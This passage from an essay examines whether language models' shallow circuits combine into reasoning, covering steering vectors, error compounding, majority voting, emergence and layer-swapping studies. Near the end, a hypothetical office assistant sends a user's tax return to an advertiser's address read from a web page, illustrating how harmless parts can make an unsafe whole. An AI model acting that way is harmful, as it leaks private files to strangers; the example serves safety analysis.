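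Imitation can also reuse what a model learned in pretraining. In *Reasoning Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations*, Ward, Lin and colleagues studied backtracking, in which a model writes something like "Wait" and reconsiders. They found a direction in the activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a base model. Adding it did not make the base model backtrack, but it did make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model derived from the same base, do so. Presumably the later training connected an existing signal to circuits that act on it.

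### Algorithmic primitives

In *Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) looked for reusable steps, which they call algorithmic primitives, inside Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version fine-tuned for reasoning. Their main task was the travelling salesperson problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Useful primitives include calculating a distance, going to the nearest unvisited city and comparing two routes. Each is much larger than the arithmetic heuristics that researchers have found in single neurons.

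To identify primitives, they recorded Phi-4's activity at layer 17 while it processed its own solutions and had an algorithm sort the recordings into 50 clusters. They then read the text around the tokens in each cluster to see what the model was doing there. For each promising cluster, they averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads to get a vector v, which they could add to the residual stream h with strength α:

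h′ = h + αv

The vector for "nearest neighbour" increased the proportion of such routes by up to 56%, and the one for "generate path" increased the number of routes by up to 144%. A vector for checking and comparing produced more than seven times as many checks. The effects were not very specific, since the vector for calculating distances also roughly tripled the number of checks. These figures are the largest effects across several layers and strengths, so typical effects were smaller.

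Researchers could combine some primitives by adding their vectors. One vector made Llama-3-8B find the last point on a path, and another made it choose the point with the higher reward. With both vectors added, the model could compare the ends of two paths without examples about as well as it could with examples but without the vectors. The effect was weaker in both Phi-4 models. Adding two vectors is also a simpler kind of composition than the argument requires, because the researchers can add each vector without first knowing the result of the other step.

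On the travelling salesperson problem, Phi-4 tended either to search exhaustively or to guess a route and stop there. Phi-4-Reasoning was more consistent. It used the nearest-neighbour rule more, and it checked its work and recalled the instructions more often, although its fine-tuning had not included this problem. The researchers could shift Phi-4 towards this behaviour by adding vectors extracted from its work on competition mathematics. The fine-tuned model therefore seems to use many of the same primitives, but in different proportions and at different times. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because it only contrasts the models before and after fine-tuning for reasoning.

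### Shortcuts that get in the way

Training reinforces whatever reduces the error on its data, and sometimes a shortcut does that sooner than a general method. In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) show how an early shortcut can make composition harder to learn later. In their task, each clause defines a variable by applying an operation, such as reflecting a triangle, to the previous variable. The clauses come in random order, and the model has to work out every variable.

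BERT is a transformer with separate weights for each layer, while ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer. Both learned the first task perfectly for the four-clause lists they had trained on. ALBERT could also handle the fifth and sixth variables, but BERT did no better than chance on them. In smaller versions of the models, ALBERT's attention mostly went from each clause to the one before, as if the model were following the chain. Attention in BERT's later layers concentrated on a single token in the first clause, regardless of which variable the model was computing.

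The researchers then trained the small models on three related tasks in turn and tested them on problems that mixed all three. ALBERT got the fifth variable right about 35% of the time, or nearly 60% if it kept seeing examples from earlier tasks. When trained on the full mixture from the start, it got 85%. Gradually combining the tasks during training brought ALBERT close to that level, but BERT still did worse than when it was trained on the full mixture from the start. Redman and colleagues conclude that BERT's early shortcut had become entrenched.

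The task is tiny, and attention patterns alone don't prove which method a model uses. Pretraining also mixes many subjects from the start, so it resembles the full mixture more than the separate tasks. The result may be more relevant to later training, when developers often teach skills in stages.

Kumar and colleagues (2025) suggest a more general obstacle. Their "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis says that a network can give the right outputs even when it is poorly organised internally. A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity in several unconnected places, and entangled if changing one feature also disturbs unrelated ones. Either problem would make the network's parts harder to reuse.

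Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose which pictures would produce the next generation. The researchers used gradient descent, the usual training method for language models, to train other networks to draw the same pictures. The two sets of networks produced almost identical pictures but had different internal structures. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that did not correspond to parts of the skull.

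A language model has to predict an enormous variety of text with a limited number of weights, which should favour shared parts. A network that draws only one skull never has to reuse anything, so the comparison may exaggerate the problem for language models. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem, but their experiments were on pictures and can't show whether they do.

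The circuits found so far in language models give mixed evidence on whether training produces parts that fit together. Addition in Llama3-8B uses thousands of neurons and overlapping rules, and looks rather fractured. But swapping "France" for "China" in a Claude model suggests that several circuits can share one representation, at least for countries.

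## How unreliable steps can give reliable results

If each of n steps is right with probability p, independently of the others, and nothing repairs a mistake, the whole chain is right with probability pⁿ. A model that gets 99% of steps right therefore has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. This is a problem for the argument's fourth premise, that errors in individual mechanisms do not make the result unreliable. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

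Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to make a more hopeful point. The number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the chain ten times as long.

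The result also depends on what counts as a step. If a model writes "so" instead of "therefore", its proof is still valid. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) focuses on errors at "key tokens" rather than treating every token as a chance to fail.

### Von Neumann's majority votes

Engineers had the same problem with early computers, whose vacuum tubes often failed. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could work reliably when its parts did not.

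His basic idea was to run three copies of a machine and add a part, the majority organ, that outputs whatever at least two of them agree on. The majority organ can fail too, with probability ε. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, then at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, and the error rate after the vote is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Suppose the copies are wrong 5% of the time and the majority organ fails 1% of the time. One vote reduces the error rate to 1.7%. A second vote, among the results of three such groups, reduces it to about 1.1%. More rounds can't bring it below 1%, because the last majority organ still fails 1% of the time. If the organ's failure rate, ε, is 1/6 or more, each round brings the error rate closer to 50%, which is no better than a coin toss.

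The limit of 1/6 applies only when all three inputs ought to be the same. A working machine also has to combine different inputs, and then an error in any of them may spoil the output. Von Neumann's first full construction alternates computing with voting and requires parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time. Each step added to the longest chain roughly triples the number of parts, so a chain of 160 steps would need about 10⁷⁶ parts, which he noted was more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

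Von Neumann therefore proposed a second method, multiplexing, which replaces each wire with a bundle of thousands. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are active and "no" if at most 7% are. After each computation, further parts take many small votes among randomly mixed wires, which pushes the bundle back towards having all or none of its wires active. This works if the parts fail less than 1.07% of the time. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires gives a wrong or unclear signal about 3% of the time, and a bundle of 10,000 does so less than once in a billion operations. According to Warren McCulloch's *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

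A language model also cleans up its signal in this way when it writes a token. The vector behind the choice may be noisy, but if the model chooses "42" over "43", even narrowly, the next pass starts from the standard vector for "42". Gács (1986) points out that information stored during a computation decays unless something maintains it. Written tokens, including wrong ones, don't decay.

### A hundred steps at 90%

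Language models often make more errors than von Neumann could allow his parts, but an ordinary computer program can count their votes without making mistakes. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and a program takes a majority vote among several copies after every step:

| Copies | One step is right | All 100 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 6% |
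| 5 | 99.1% | 42% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 76% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 91% |

Voting after every step is essential. If nine copies each worked through all 100 steps alone, the chance that even one would make no mistakes would be about 0.02%, so a vote on their final answers would be almost useless.

The calculation also assumes that each copy is right more often than not. If copies were right 40% of the time and otherwise all gave the same wrong answer, a vote among nine would be right only 27% of the time. Voting can still work at 40% if the wrong answers are all different, because the right answer may then be the most common.

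The least realistic assumption is that errors are independent. Suppose every copy gets the same 90% of steps right and the same 10% wrong. Average accuracy is still 90%, but adding copies doesn't correct any of the errors.

### Why copies share errors

Copies of a model have the same weights, so given the same prompt, they assign the same probabilities to the next token. Their answers differ only because the program running them picks tokens partly at random. If the weights make a wrong answer the most likely one, it will usually be the most common answer among the copies.

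*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) expresses this as an effective number of votes. If N votes have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The study measured correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among samples from the same model. Even at 0.53, a hundred samples are worth fewer than two independent votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the same point with a formula in which the uncertainty of the vote never shrinks to zero, however many copies take part.

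Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they can make the same errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) notes that models from one family tend to share training data, architecture and weaknesses. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models share more errors if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate.

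*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

Voting works well for some tasks. *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a model wrote several chains of thought for each problem and gave the most common answer. This raised accuracy on grade-school math problems by 17.9 percentage points. A model can get such a problem wrong in many ways, so wrong answers are less likely to match than correct ones.

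### A million steps without an error

The most impressive demonstration of voting is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that made one error per 1,000 moves would make about a thousand errors.

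The researchers used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for each vote on a move. Each call received the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. The system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, a lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

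1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 99.9% and k at 3, this gives about one wrong decision per billion moves. The system solved the puzzle without an error.

People supplied most of the task's structure. They divided the puzzle into single moves, and their program counted the votes and passed the position from one move to the next. The prompt also contained a rule that determines every move: if the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model only had to apply this rule. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested execution and left out what they call "insight", though they mention that models often suggest this rule themselves when nobody provides one.

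In a preliminary experiment, GPT-4.1 mini also divided multiplication problems into smaller ones, with votes on how to divide them. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is better evidence that a model can find its own steps, but people still designed the procedure for dividing and voting.

Small steps are necessary because voting only works if several samples give the same answer. Suppose each call had to produce 10,000 moves, with an average of one error per 1,000. Only about one answer in 22,000 would be entirely right, so the system would need tens of thousands of samples to get two matching correct answers.

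Even on these tiny steps, the model tended to repeat some errors. In a trial of 10,000 random moves, two runs never got the same move wrong. Over the full puzzle, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, which they took as signs of confusion. One move still took 18 votes. In the two wrong answers they published for it, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk for the top one.

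### When a model reads its own mistakes

In the Hanoi experiment, the input to each call included no earlier mistakes. A model's input normally includes what it has already written, and Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes in that text can cause further errors. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt contained both the facts and the plan, so the model could fail only in carrying out the plan.

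All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. It would have had an 86% chance if its accuracy had stayed at 99%, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen proportion were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat when all the earlier answers were correct, so the length of the text was part of the problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the effect of length for up to 100 turns, but their own errors still led to more errors. This may be because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in a similar way, so earlier mistakes make further mistakes more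 likely. In such cases, pⁿ overestimates the chance of getting all n steps right if p is the accuracy on the first step.

Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought before each answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue the pattern, or deleting their earlier chains may have helped. They also did not refer back to their earlier answers.

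The researchers then gave models many words in a single turn and measured how many they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even very large models managed no more than six. With a chain of thought, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If errors were independent and never repaired, GPT-5's result would mean about one error per 10,000 steps.

Voting did not make up for the lack of a chain of thought. Sinha and colleagues had Gemma3-12B answer each question repeatedly without a chain, until it had used as many tokens as a chain would, and took the most common answer. The model improved only slightly. Without a chain, models could hardly add two numbers in one turn, so the right answer may seldom have been the most common.

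### Checking and backtracking

Under the formula pⁿ, a single error makes the final answer wrong, but a model can detect a mistake in its chain of thought and go back to correct it. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that reasoning models checked a recent step 19.1 times per chain on average and the final answer 6.1 times. When a model corrected a step, the new version was more likely to be right and to contribute to a correct answer. Checks of the final answer mostly repeated it, whether it was right or wrong.

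*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that 85–95% of checks confirmed an earlier step. Most of the checked steps may have been right, so this doesn't mean that the models missed errors. If the figures from both studies applied to the same model, its 19 checks would lead to between one and three corrections per chain, which could be enough for a long calculation to reach the right answer.

*RiddleBench* (2025) tested how often QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, catches errors by showing it reasoning known to be wrong. It recognised the flaws in another model's reasoning 44.1% of the time, but in its own only 17.3% of the time. Suppose a model with 90% accuracy per step caught 17.3% of its errors, never rejected a correct step, and got one more attempt after each error it caught. Its chance of completing 100 steps correctly would rise from 0.003% to only about 0.015%.

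Asking a model to check its own work may not help much. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total on every turn, the Gemma3 models did better at first but ran out of room for text. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check.

Training models to check their own work is more effective than instructing them to do it. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models became much better at judging their own solutions after training on that task, and they also corrected more errors while reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models that reason in internal vectors can switch answers without writing anything. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, they settled on one answer for several steps before switching to another. They were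 more accurate on those questions than on the rest, although only 52% of the switches led to the right answer.

An external checker, such as a program that tests code or verifies a proof, can make a much bigger difference. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that models often fail to repair their reasoning without informative outside feedback. With a perfect checker, a model needs only one correct attempt, even if a wrong answer is more common. If each attempt is 90% accurate, three independent attempts per step raise the chance of getting a step right to 99.9% and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly to 90%. With majority voting among three attempts instead, the chance of completing all 100 steps correctly is only 6%.

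On the questions about Colombian law, the 15 models together would score 98.4% instead of 84.3% if a checker could always pick out a correct answer from their attempts. But no program can verify most legal answers, and even a perfect checker can't help if every attempt is wrong.

### Redundancy inside the network

A model may also have several mechanisms for the same job. In GPT-2's name-copying circuit, backup heads take over when researchers ablate the heads that normally copy the name. In Llama3-8B, several types of neuron support each answer to an addition problem at the same time. A commenter on the LessWrong post *llms as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* mentioned experiments in which swapping neighbouring layers of a network barely affected its performance.

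This kind of redundancy protects a model from damage, but the parts of a trained network don't fail at random as vacuum tubes do. They produce essentially the same output each time they get the same input, and their errors come from rules that don't suit the input or from interference between features. A backup head doesn't help if it copies the same wrong name. Redundancy inside the network therefore corrects errors only if the mechanisms tend to go wrong on different inputs. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the path that finds the last digit can make up for an imprecise estimate of the sum.

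Sampling several answers reuses the same mechanisms and varies only the tokens the model writes. It can correct an unlucky choice of token, but if the model's mechanisms make a wrong answer the most likely one, more samples will mostly repeat it. Sinha and colleagues suggested that larger models may complete longer tasks because they have more redundant circuits. They tried to imitate this redundancy by voting among a smaller model's outputs, but the gains were much smaller than those from using a larger model. Larger models may also have better mechanisms, not just more of them, but the researchers did not look inside the models to check.

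## What it means for a whole to differ in kind from its parts

Suppose that circuits do combine and that their errors stay under control. A critic can still say that the result is just a larger amount of crude processing. According to the fifth premise, a whole can have properties that none of its parts has. The LessWrong commenter went further and thought that a model's total behaviour may be "very different in kind" from the local behaviour behind it. That phrase could mean at least five things:

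- The whole has a property that no part has.
- The property depends on the arrangement of the parts.
- The whole can solve a class of problems that no part can solve.
- One can derive the whole's behaviour from its parts only by working through their interactions (weak emergence).
- One can't derive it from the parts at all, even in principle (strong emergence).

Wholes very commonly have properties that none of their parts have. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, gives decks of cards and filing cabinets as examples. It is unremarkable that one can shuffle a deck but not a single card. If the fifth premise means only that a whole can have a property its parts lack, it is true but gives the critic no reason to change their mind.

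A more demanding test is whether the whole can solve a larger class of problems than its parts can. A fixed number of shallow circuits in a row is still a shallow circuit, so a single forward pass belongs to the same complexity class, TC0, as the circuits within it. But a chain of thought can grow longer with the size of the problem, and long chains can probably solve problems that no single pass can. By this test, a model can differ in kind from its circuits only if it writes out its steps.

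### When a whole is only the sum of its parts

Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, analysed emergence by first asking when it is absent. A property is a mere aggregate, he argued, if it meets four conditions, which he discussed at length in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006):

1. Rearrangement: the property stays the same when parts change places, or when equivalent parts replace them.
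2. Size: adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property.
3. Regrouping: the property stays the same if one takes the whole apart and puts it back together in different groups.
4. No interaction: the parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing the property.

A property that fails any of these is emergent to some degree. Such a property can still be explained in terms of the parts. For example, an electronic oscillator consists of a coil, a capacitor and a resistor connected to a voltage source. None of these parts oscillates alone, but a textbook formula gives the circuit's frequency from their properties.

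Here is how the conditions apply to the weight of a heap, the output of a computer made of logic gates, an induction pair continuing a repeated sequence, and a chain of thought that tracks the ball under five cups:

| Condition | Heap's weight | Computer's output | Induction pair | Five cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrangement | Holds | Fails: exchanging an "and" gate for an "or" gate can change the output | Fails: the head that records the previous token must come first | Fails: if moves 2 and 3 change places, the ball ends at 3 instead of 1 |
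| Size | Holds | Fails: an adder may not add at all without one of its gates | Fails: one head alone does not do half the job | Holds: another move just gives another position |
| Regrouping | Holds | Fails: most ways of regrouping the gates break the connections | Fails: running the heads separately and adding their outputs does not continue the sequence | Holds: one can combine neighbouring moves first |
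| No interaction | Holds | Fails: a gate's output depends on its inputs together | Fails: the second head searches for what the first one wrote | Fails: the effect of a move depends on where the ball already is |

The conditions apply to properties, so the same object can have some properties that are aggregates and others that are not. The weight of a heap of rocks is an aggregate, but its stability depends on how the rocks are arranged. Very few properties meet all four conditions for being an aggregate. Mass is the only one that does among the examples Wimsatt tabulates. Even volume fails, because salt and water take up less space mixed than they do separately.

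The subtraction neurons in Llama3-8B are more like the heap than the computer. Each neuron adds votes to a shared total. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes nothing, and adding neurons mostly adds votes. No single neuron can subtract, so the whole has a property its parts lack. But that property is close to a sum, apart from the final choice of the highest total, and the critic's description of the model as a lot of heuristics is fairly accurate here, though much less so for an induction pair.

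Wimsatt also warns that a property may look like an aggregate only because of unexamined assumptions. Suppose three amplifiers in a row multiply a signal by 2, 3 and 5. Together they multiply it by 30 in any order, if each works perfectly at every volume. Real amplifiers distort strong signals and miss weak ones, so their order matters. A language model could similarly look like an aggregate on easy text but not on harder tasks.

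### What happens when layers change places

Researchers can test the rearrangement condition directly because all of a transformer's layers read from and add to the same residual stream. They can swap layers, skip them, or run several in parallel on the same input, then measure how well the model still works. They don't retrain the model, so the layers can't adapt to the changes.

According to Csordás and colleagues, models are remarkably robust to changes to their layers on most tasks, but every paper they reviewed on this found math to be an exception. For example, *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) tested Llama2-7B and other models. Reversing, skipping or parallelising the middle layers usually did the most damage on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and ARC, a set of science questions. It did less damage on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a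 scene, and Winogrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The paper suggests that some order-dependent reasoning may be happening within a single pass.

*Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021), an earlier study of models fine-tuned for single tasks, fits this pattern. Skipping more than two neighbouring middle layers badly hurt performance on two tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another. Performance on judging whether a film review was positive dropped less until three or four layers were skipped.

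However, math may be sensitive for another reason. Models usually write out their solutions to GSM8K problems, so even a small loss of accuracy per token adds up, while a question that needs only one token would hardly be affected. This can't explain the result for ARC, whose questions are multiple-choice. But Csordás and colleagues chose math for their experiments because it should require combining intermediate results across many layers, and they found no evidence of such deep composition. The layer experiments show that order matters more for some tasks than for others, but not that the difference comes from reasoning.

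A model's robustness to swapping layers is weaker evidence for the critic's view than it seems. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers, and swapping two neighbours changes the order of only one pair. Reversing a block of ten changes only 45. In Gemma-2-9B, the typical heads for the four stages of the logic problem are at least three layers apart, so swapping any two neighbouring layers would leave them in the right order. A layer is also a large part, with many heads and thousands of neurons, most of which may be irrelevant to a given question.

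One reader of the LessWrong theory took these experiments as support for composability, because layers that still work in a new position must be able to use one another's output. But if the order of the layers made no difference at all, the model would meet the rearrangement condition and look more like a heap. The argument works only if the parts share a format but do something different when their order changes, as the parts of an induction pair do.

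### Working through the interactions

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers a system of small parts and a rule for how they change from one moment to the next. Bedau defines a large-scale property of the system as weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, such as the starting state, but only by simulation. Simulation here means applying the rule repeatedly and seeing whether the property appears.

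His main example is the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of square cells. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. The glider, a pattern of five living cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Arrangements of gliders and other patterns can act as logic gates, and the game's inventor, John Conway, proved that such gates can form a universal computer.

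Another pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, expands irregularly and throws off gliders. Bedau wrote that, as far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it grows forever was to run the game. It stops growing after 1,103 steps. But a property is weakly emergent only if no shortcut for predicting it exists, not just if we don't know of one. Even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to run the simulation, though it could do so faster than we can.

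Some written computations probably meet this definition, such as repeated squaring, if cryptographers are right that it has no shortcut. The induction pair does not meet it. Once researchers know what the two heads do, they can predict, without running the model, that it will continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. A property can therefore depend on how the parts are arranged without being weakly emergent, and a good explanation of a circuit may show that its behaviour was never weakly emergent. For most of what language models do, nobody has found a shortcut or proved that none exists.

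Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, thinks that weak emergence requires more than the lack of a shortcut. The large-scale behaviour must also be compressible, meaning that a shorter description can capture it. This excludes behaviour that is merely complicated. One sentence can describe a glider's path, but a cloud of scattered cells may require a list of their positions.

Chalmers uses "weak emergence" more loosely, for facts that are unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. By that definition, whether a model's ability is emergent depends partly on what the observer expected. In an older note included in the paper, he tried defining emergence more narrowly, as complex, interesting behaviour that comes from combining simple mechanisms in simple ways. In his words, "something stupid buys you something smart". He counted neural networks as an example but excluded ordinary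 computer programs, because a programmer supplies their complicated organisation.

A large language model may be closer to the program. Its neurons are simple and its layers repeat one design, but training has set billions of weights that determine how these parts work together. Much of the "something smart" comes from this organisation, so the argument needs its third premise, about training.

Strong emergence would require facts about the whole that do not follow from the parts and their arrangement. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. Bedau considers the idea logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic", and finds little sign that it is needed in any science. The argument about language models doesn't rely on it either, because a computer derives every word a model writes from the weights, the prompt and any random numbers used to choose tokens. The argument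 also doesn't depend on whether a model is conscious, since it concerns only reasoning, which is defined by how steps lead to a conclusion.

### Two mistakes about parts and wholes

The fallacy of composition is concluding that a whole has some property just because each of its parts has it. Such conclusions are sometimes true, since a wall of clay bricks has bricks that together are made of clay, but a wall of light bricks may still be heavy. The critic makes this mistake by arguing that a model must be shallow because its circuits are. By the rough count for GPT-3, a forward pass can take hundreds of times as many elementary steps in sequence as a single neuron, and a chain of 1,000 tokens could take nearly eight million steps.

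The opposite mistake is to assume that a whole differs in kind from its parts because it could. The eight million steps, for example, are an upper limit, and a model may use them to repeat itself. The commenter wrote only that the total behaviour "may" be different in kind, which is correct. Showing that it is different requires evidence about a particular model and task, such as an experiment in which changing one circuit's result changes what a later circuit does.

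People on both sides can make either mistake. An enthusiast who concludes from one sophisticated circuit that the whole model is sophisticated also commits the fallacy of composition.

### Sudden jumps in ability

Researchers have also looked for differences in kind by comparing small models with large ones. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On several tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, accuracy stayed close to chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply, which suggested that something new had appeared.

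Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. As its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, following the same formula, pⁿ, that applies to chains of steps. A score that gives partial credit would show steady improvement. They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two measures, one of which requires an exact match.

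Okawa and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect with a less artificial cause. They trained image generators on simple objects and tested them on new combinations of properties such as shape, colour and size. Success depended on the product of the separate skills, so it came late and rather suddenly, although each skill had improved gradually. The multiplication comes from the task rather than the scoring method, because an image of a large blue triangle is correct only if its size, colour and shape are all right.

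Neither result shows that the whole is the same in kind as its parts. If the gates in an adding machine gradually became more reliable, its chance of giving a right answer would follow the same smooth formula, but the machine would still depend on its wiring and do something that no single gate can. A sudden jump in performance doesn't establish a difference in kind either, since a scoring rule can produce one. Induction heads show both a jump and a difference in kind. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that they form during a short period of training, but the reason to call them more than an aggregate is how they work, not how quickly they form.

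Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) also ask for more than a jump in scores. They argue that in the study of complex systems, a claim of emergence normally comes with a new and simpler description at a higher level. For example, engineers describe a fluid by its pressure and flow and ignore individual molecules. Researchers who make a similar claim about a language model should identify higher-level variables inside it that allow a simpler description of what it does. The experiment that replaced "France" with "China" in a Claude model gives some evidence of such variables, because one change altered the answers to several different questions. But such swaps often failed, so a description in terms of these variables would leave out much of what the model does.

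Later work has not fully settled the dispute about jumps. Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their prediction error in pretraining instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the error fell below a certain level, even with measures that give partial credit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, lists emergent generalization among the subjects that need further theoretical tools. It also notes that a scaling law, which relates performance to quantities such as model size, may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism. The way tasks are scored probably explains many of the reported jumps, but perhaps not all.

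### Do aligned parts make an aligned whole?

The LessWrong author's hopes for alignment depend on whether alignment is an aggregate property. The author guessed that ordinary safety training aligns almost every circuit individually, to the extent that such a shallow program can be misaligned at all. A trillion-parameter model would contain fewer than a quadrillion circuits, by the author's "extremely speculative" estimate, and thorough enough training could check nearly all of them. Making a model safe would then mostly mean finding the bad circuits and weakening or deleting them.

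Another writer on the forum had argued that properties such as being interpretable or aligned do not carry over from parts to wholes. Someone can understand transistors, processors, compilers and the code that trains a neural network without understanding what the trained network is doing. A supervisor could check every logic gate in a computer as it ran a malicious program and never see a gate do anything wrong.

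An office assistant might have three mechanisms. One copies the most recent email address in its text into the "To" field. Another attaches the file that best matches the user's request. The third sends the message once it has an address and an attachment. Each mechanism is harmless on its own and passes any reasonable test. A user asks the assistant to email their tax return to their accountant and gives it her address. Before choosing the file, the assistant opens a web page to check which form she needs. The page ends with an advertiser's email address, so the assistant sends the tax return to the advertiser.

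None of the three mechanisms is faulty by itself. If the first one runs before the assistant opens the web page, the same three send the file to the accountant. Safety here depends on the order of the parts and on their interaction, so it fails two of Wimsatt's conditions, and checking the parts separately is not enough. If a model did contain a quadrillion circuits, it would have about 10³⁰ ordered pairs to check, and checking pairs might still miss this fault, because it involves three mechanisms.

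It may not even be clear which parts to check. Wimsatt borrows the biologist Richard Levins's distinction between composed systems, such as an engineer's circuit, and evolved ones. One can learn everything about a part of a composed system by studying it in isolation, but the parts of an evolved system developed together, and it may be hard to say what the relevant parts are. A trained network resembles an evolved system in this respect. For example, repeated searches for the copying mechanism in the Pythia models found different sets of connections that did the same job.

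Aligned parts need not make a misaligned whole. People in the same discussion pointed out that engineers build very complicated systems that remain understandable, partly by controlling how the parts can affect one another. The assistant would be safe if its first mechanism could read addresses only from the user's request. A transformer has few such barriers because all its components share the residual stream.

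The LessWrong author's conclusion could still be partly right for a different reason. Safety training usually rewards or penalises whole answers, so it tests combinations of circuits rather than individual ones. It can remove harmful combinations that occur in training, but it gives much less assurance about others. For this reason, one commenter expected this kind of alignment to hold mainly on inputs that resemble the training data. If training never included a web page with a second address, the assistant could pass every test and still have the fault.

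## Whether the combined behaviour is reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku used "Texas" as an intermediate result when it named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. That was a small piece of reasoning by the definition used so far, which requires only linked steps that each feed into the next. A sceptic can accept the experiment and still think reasoning requires more. The truth of the sixth premise, that the combined behaviour of the circuits amounts to reasoning, therefore depends partly on how one defines reasoning.

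Most arguments on the subject rely on one or more of four criteria:

1. The system uses its intermediate results. Interpretability researchers test for this when they swap one result for another.
2. Its procedure also works on new combinations and longer problems. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of AI, applies this criterion in Communications of the ACM's *A knockout blow for LLMs*, where he argues that reasoning models "fail to reason beyond the distribution reliably", meaning on problems unlike those in their training data.
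3. It follows the logical form of a problem, so familiar wording or a likely-sounding answer makes no difference. Anyone who thinks of reasoning as the application of exact rules would insist on this.
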